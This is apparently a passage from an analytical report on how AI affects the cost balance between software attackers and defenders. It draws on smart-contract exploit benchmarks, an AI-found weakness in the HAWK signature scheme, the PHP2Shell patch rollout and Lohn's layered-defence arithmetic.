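Delay also reduces the chance of finding an attack before a thief uses it. Gervais and Zhou estimated how often A1, using o3-pro, would have found a working attack before the real thief struck. The chance was 46.5% if it started as soon as the flaw appeared, 27% if it started a day later and 21% after a week. Their abstract gives a much steeper fall, from 86–89% to 6–21%, but the first range covers only whether A1 would finish in time, while the second also covers whether it would find the attack.

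### A finding that could not yet do damage

The cost of finding a flaw can be very different from the cost of causing damage with it. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) described an attack on HAWK, a digital signature scheme (a method of checking that a message or website is authentic). HAWK was a candidate for a US standard meant to withstand future quantum computers, and had survived two years of expert review. Claude Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, took about 60 hours and $100,000 of computing to find the attack.

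The attack halves HAWK's effective key size. For the smallest version, the expected work of recovering a key fell from 2⁶⁴ steps to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. But larger keys remained impractical to attack, and nobody had deployed HAWK, which Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026) calls an experimental system. An attacker who had spent the same $100,000 could have caused no damage with the result, so the cost of causing $1 million of damage this way was infinite.

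The finding was probably worth much more to defenders than it cost. If 100 million devices had adopted HAWK and replacing it cost $10 per device, finding the weakness before adoption would have saved $1 billion at a cost of $100,000. The $100,000 excludes the researcher's pay and any searches that found nothing, so it is not the average cost of such a discovery.

### Checking and repairing

A defender has to check a finding before acting on it. The HAWK attack was fairly easy to check because the researchers could run it. Mythos also improved an attack on a weakened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind, but that attack is far too slow to run. The model took a week to find it, and two researchers took nearly a month to become confident that it was correct. An attacker can try each finding and throw away any that don't work, while a program's maintainers have to consider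 every plausible report.

Repair is harder for AI than detection, at least in smart contracts. *CyberChainBench* (2026) tested models on finding, exploiting and repairing flaws in the same set of contracts. The best model at detection was 56.4% accurate, while the best at repair produced an acceptable fix 21.3% of the time. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro blocked the attack in 98.9% of cases, but only 1.1% of its repairs were acceptable, because the others stopped the contract from working for ordinary users. Gemini's repairs cost $21.86 per attempt, or about $2,000 per acceptable repair, while the cheapest model at detection cost five cents per case.

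A model that is good at finding flaws may be mediocre at exploiting them. *Re-Evaluating EVMBench* (2026) tested 15 combinations of models and tools, and the best earned only 61% of the available points for exploitation. This casts doubt on an earlier benchmark's conclusion that discovery was the main obstacle, which implied that exploiting a known flaw was easy. Claude Opus 4.6 led by a wide margin at detection, but the smaller Sonnet 4.6 was better at exploitation. An analyst therefore can't describe AI's effect on software security as a single fall in cost across these tasks.

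### From repair to installation

A repair protects nobody until someone installs it. In October 2026 the maintainers of PHP, a programming language that runs a large share of the world's websites, had to quickly repair two critical flaws that could let an outsider run code on a web server. Irei (2026), in *PHP2Shell postmortem*, counts them among the flaws that AI discovered that month.

The maintainers had started work on the repair late, having known about one of the flaws for two years (Ferreira, 2026, *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago*). They brought the release forward when identifiers for the flaws began circulating online (EconoTimes, 2026, *PHP’s Emergency Fixes Highlight Reliance on Limited Security Staff*). Even so, the first attempts at exploitation came on 17 October, four days before the repairs, and mass activity began soon after the repairs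 (Arghire, 2026, *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*).

Thousands of separate organisations then had to install the repair. A volunteer prepared installable packages. InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026) describes operators who spent the day working out whether they ran PHP at all, where to get the package and how to tell whether it had worked. Versions 8.1 and older received no official repair, according to Censys' *PHP2Shell Exposure Tracker*. PHP also runs inside old routers and office equipment, as the security practitioner Adrian Sanabria pointed out, so some owners may not know they have it. Kelly's *Fixes issued for critical PHP vulnerabilities* (2026) reports that security agencies told operators to install the repair or take their systems offline. Going offline would itself disrupt the operators' services.

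The damage appears to have been small. SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* reported confirmed exploitation but no mass attacks, although Arghire had described mass activity soon after the release. In the second week, Sanabria knew of no actual breaches, only successful attacks on decoy servers. Kelly had reported a working exploit online, but Sanabria judged that none of the public exploits worked. Two security firms had private versions that did.

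Irei asks whether the alarm was justified or an overreaction. The lack of breaches doesn't show that it was an overreaction, because the alarm may have made people install the repair sooner. Either way, defenders spent time and money responding. If a million organisations each spent four hours on the problem at $50 an hour, they would have spent $200 million in total, far more than any search described here cost. Nobody seems to have recorded the true figure.

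### Organisations that patch slowly

Some organisations would have been slow to install the PHP repair even with perfect instructions. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* cites a British government survey in which only 32% of businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks. Only 40% used two-factor authentication, and 19% had given staff any security training in the past year.

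This neglect may have been a reasonable risk, because there were far more vulnerable companies than skilled attackers, and the attackers had to choose among them. *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits* (2025) describes how some put great effort into one valuable target, such as a bank, while others built a single attack that would work on millions of victims. Software with few users was easy to break into but not worth a skilled attacker's time.

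Cheap AI labour changes that calculation. Suppose 20 small firms use the same obscure program, and an attacker could steal $1,000 from each. If finding and exploiting a flaw takes $30,000 of a specialist's time, the attack would lose money. If AI can do the same work for $2,000, the attacker makes $18,000, so the firms are no longer safe even though their defences haven't changed.

Speed is the other problem. The security company Patchstack estimates that mass attacks on the most exploitable flaws in WordPress, a popular system for building websites, begin after a median of five hours (webhosting.today, 2026). A firm that installs updates after seven days instead of 14 halves the time it is exposed, but gains nothing if attackers reach every vulnerable site on the first day. It may have to update much faster before it is any safer. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* argues that matching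 today's best defenders won't be enough, because AI will let attackers develop exploits sooner.

Automatic updates work for most sites, but they can fail without the owner noticing. Falcon Internet, a hosting company, cites data from the security firm Defiant showing that about 18% of affected WordPress sites still lacked a critical repair in mid-August 2026, about a month after its release, even though WordPress had forced the update. The figure is second-hand, from a company blog, but figures for how many systems remain exposed are rare. It also shows that the same flaw can pose a very different risk to the slowest fifth of defenders than to the average one.

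### Do two searchers find the same flaws?

In the zero-day model, the effect of cheaper searching depends on how often attackers and defenders find the same flaws, how many flaws remain and how quickly developers add new ones. Earlier studies of this overlap, such as Ablon and Bogart's in 2017, looked at flaws people found with older tools, so they are poor evidence of how much discoveries overlap when both sides use AI.

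Gervais and Zhou list which of the 36 contracts each model exploited, so their results allow a more direct test. The table compares the actual overlap between models with the overlap independent searches would produce.

| Models compared | Solved by the first | Solved by the second | Solved by both | Expected if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-pro and o3 (both OpenAI) | 23 | 19 | 17 | 12 |
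| o3-pro and Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | 23 | 12 | 11 | 8 |

The overlap is larger than expected by chance in both cases, even between models from different companies, probably because some flaws are easier for every model to find. This helps defenders. If the defender uses o3-pro and repairs what it finds, an attacker using Gemini is left with only one of the 12 flaws Gemini found, compared with about four if the two models' findings were independent.

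The defender's advantage disappears if the attacker has the better model. When the two sides swap models, the attacker has o3-pro and can still use 12 of the 23 flaws it finds. The sample is small. It also contains only flaws that someone had already exploited, so it probably overstates how often both sides would find the same flaws when those flaws are harder to find.

The search of new contracts supports the same conclusion. Both agents seem to have found the same two flaws, since their exploits were worth the same total. Other people found both flaws too. An anonymous volunteer rescued the money that the first put at risk, and a thief took about $1,000 through the second, four days after the agents had found it. But two out of two is weak evidence, because outsiders would find both about 5% of the time even if they rediscovered only 22% of such flaws.

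These cases also show that finding a flaw may do little good by itself. The researchers wrote to the developers of the first contract, who did not reply, and had no way to contact the developer of the second. The PHP maintainers had known about one of their flaws for two years. The model's assumption that defenders repair the flaws they find was false in all three cases.

### Are flaws running out?

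Nobody knows how many flaws remain in well-searched code. The number found each year depends partly on how hard people look. Patchstack counted 113% more highly exploitable WordPress flaws in 2025 than in 2024. If searching increased fivefold, each unit of effort found 57% fewer flaws than the year before, which would suggest that they were running out. If searching increased by only 50%, each unit found 42% more.

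Expert review can miss a serious weakness, as it did with HAWK, though a small group of specialists had studied HAWK for two years, which is much less attention than popular software gets. Chauvin estimates that AI had already found most of the severe flaws in the code it had reviewed. That is more encouraging, but it is only a best guess.

There is even less data on new flaws. Developers released 9.4 million contracts on one blockchain, Binance Smart Chain, in the six months before Xiao and colleagues' test. At $1.22 each, scanning all of them would cost about $11.5 million. Only 2,849 met the researchers' criteria, which included having at least $1,000 available for trading, so most of the others were probably not worth attacking. These figures show how fast new code arrives, but not how many flaws it contains. Lohn (2025), in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, expects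 AI to leave defenders with more numerous and complex products to protect, but also to help them design software with fewer weaknesses.

### Eighteen arguments and no verdict

Andrew Lohn, a researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, reviewed the literature and collected nine arguments that cyberspace favours attack and nine that it favours defence. The arguments for attack include that attackers choose when and whom to strike, while defenders have more bureaucracy and must keep their systems running. The arguments for defence include that defenders control the layout of their own networks and can watch what happens inside them.

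Two of the arguments look contradictory. One is that attackers need only one success, and the other is that attackers must get through every defence. Both can be true, as in the Cloud Security Alliance's "OR-of-ANDs". A formula in Lohn's *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales* (2025) combines them. If each of n layers fails with probability p, and attackers make N independent attempts, the chance of at least one breach is

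1 − (1 − pⁿ)ᴺ.

The table shows the doubling test applied to this formula, with layers and attempts increasing together. The 43% figure is Lohn's example, and the 90% figure represents much weaker layers.

| Layers and attempts | Breach if each layer fails 43% of the time | Breach if each layer fails 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of each | 43% | 90% |
| 2 of each | 34% | 96% |
| 8 of each | 0.9% | 99% |
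| 32 of each | Under 0.01% | 67% |
| 64 of each | Under 0.01% | 7% |

Growth helps the defender from the start if the layers are moderately good, but if they are weak it helps the attacker first and the defender later, as in the zero-day model. Lohn emphasises that a few more layers can offset an enormous increase in attacks. This depends on the layers failing independently, but one flaw in shared software might defeat several at once. The formula also leaves out the cost of the layers, so it doesn't show whether a company can afford them.

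Attackers who learn from failure are more dangerous because they only have to beat each layer once. The defender must detect them before they get through all the layers. In Lohn's example, there are 15 layers, each takes about 20 attempts to beat, and each attempt has a 5% chance of exposing the attacker. Even with 100,000 attackers, the chance that any of them would succeed undetected is less than 5%.

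In his review, Lohn declines to say whether AI will favour attack or defence overall. He lists several things people mean by the balance, including the temptation to attack, the cost to each side, the damage done, the power to coerce, and the inconvenience of passwords and isolated networks. He had also earlier found cost estimates for offensive operations that differed by six orders of magnitude. He thinks it is more useful to ask which way AI will shift the balance, because the goal is to push it towards defence wherever it stands now.

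That is sensible advice for a government choosing what to fund, but even the direction of a shift depends on the measure. Suppose the price of a scan in Gervais and Zhou's model falls from $3 to $1. The attacker's break-even point falls from $6,000 to $2,000, so smaller contracts become worth robbing and attack looks easier. But the break-even point for a defender with a 10% bounty falls from $60,000 to $20,000, which is still ten times the attacker's, so the ratio between them stays the same.

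### What each measure gives for software

The measures do not agree on what AI has done so far, partly because several of them lack the data they need.

| Measure | Result so far | Missing data |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker's cost of damage, against current defences | Falling for smart contracts, at 94 cents per dollar in one 2025 search | What real attackers spend, including on failures, and costs for ordinary software |
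| Attacker's cost in equilibrium | Unknown, because defenders are still adjusting | How many developers will scan before release, and how quickly others will install repairs |
| Break-even ratio | No general figure, because studies price the attack without pricing the defence it overcame | Attack success rates at known levels of spending on both sides |
| Marginal exchange ratio | About 1 for scanning the same code with the same tool, and higher once checking and repair count, unless one repair stops many attackers | Cost of checking, repairing and installing each fix |
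| Doubling test | Unclear, since overlapping discoveries help defenders and slow installation helps attackers | Number of flaws left, arrival of new ones, and overlap for hard-to-find flaws |
| Defence burden | Probably rising | Hours that organisations spend on emergency updates |

The easiest of these gaps to fill is data on how quickly fixes are installed. Censys already tracks daily how many internet-facing PHP services have moved to a repaired version. Similar counts for other widely used software would show how long defenders remain exposed after a fix is available.
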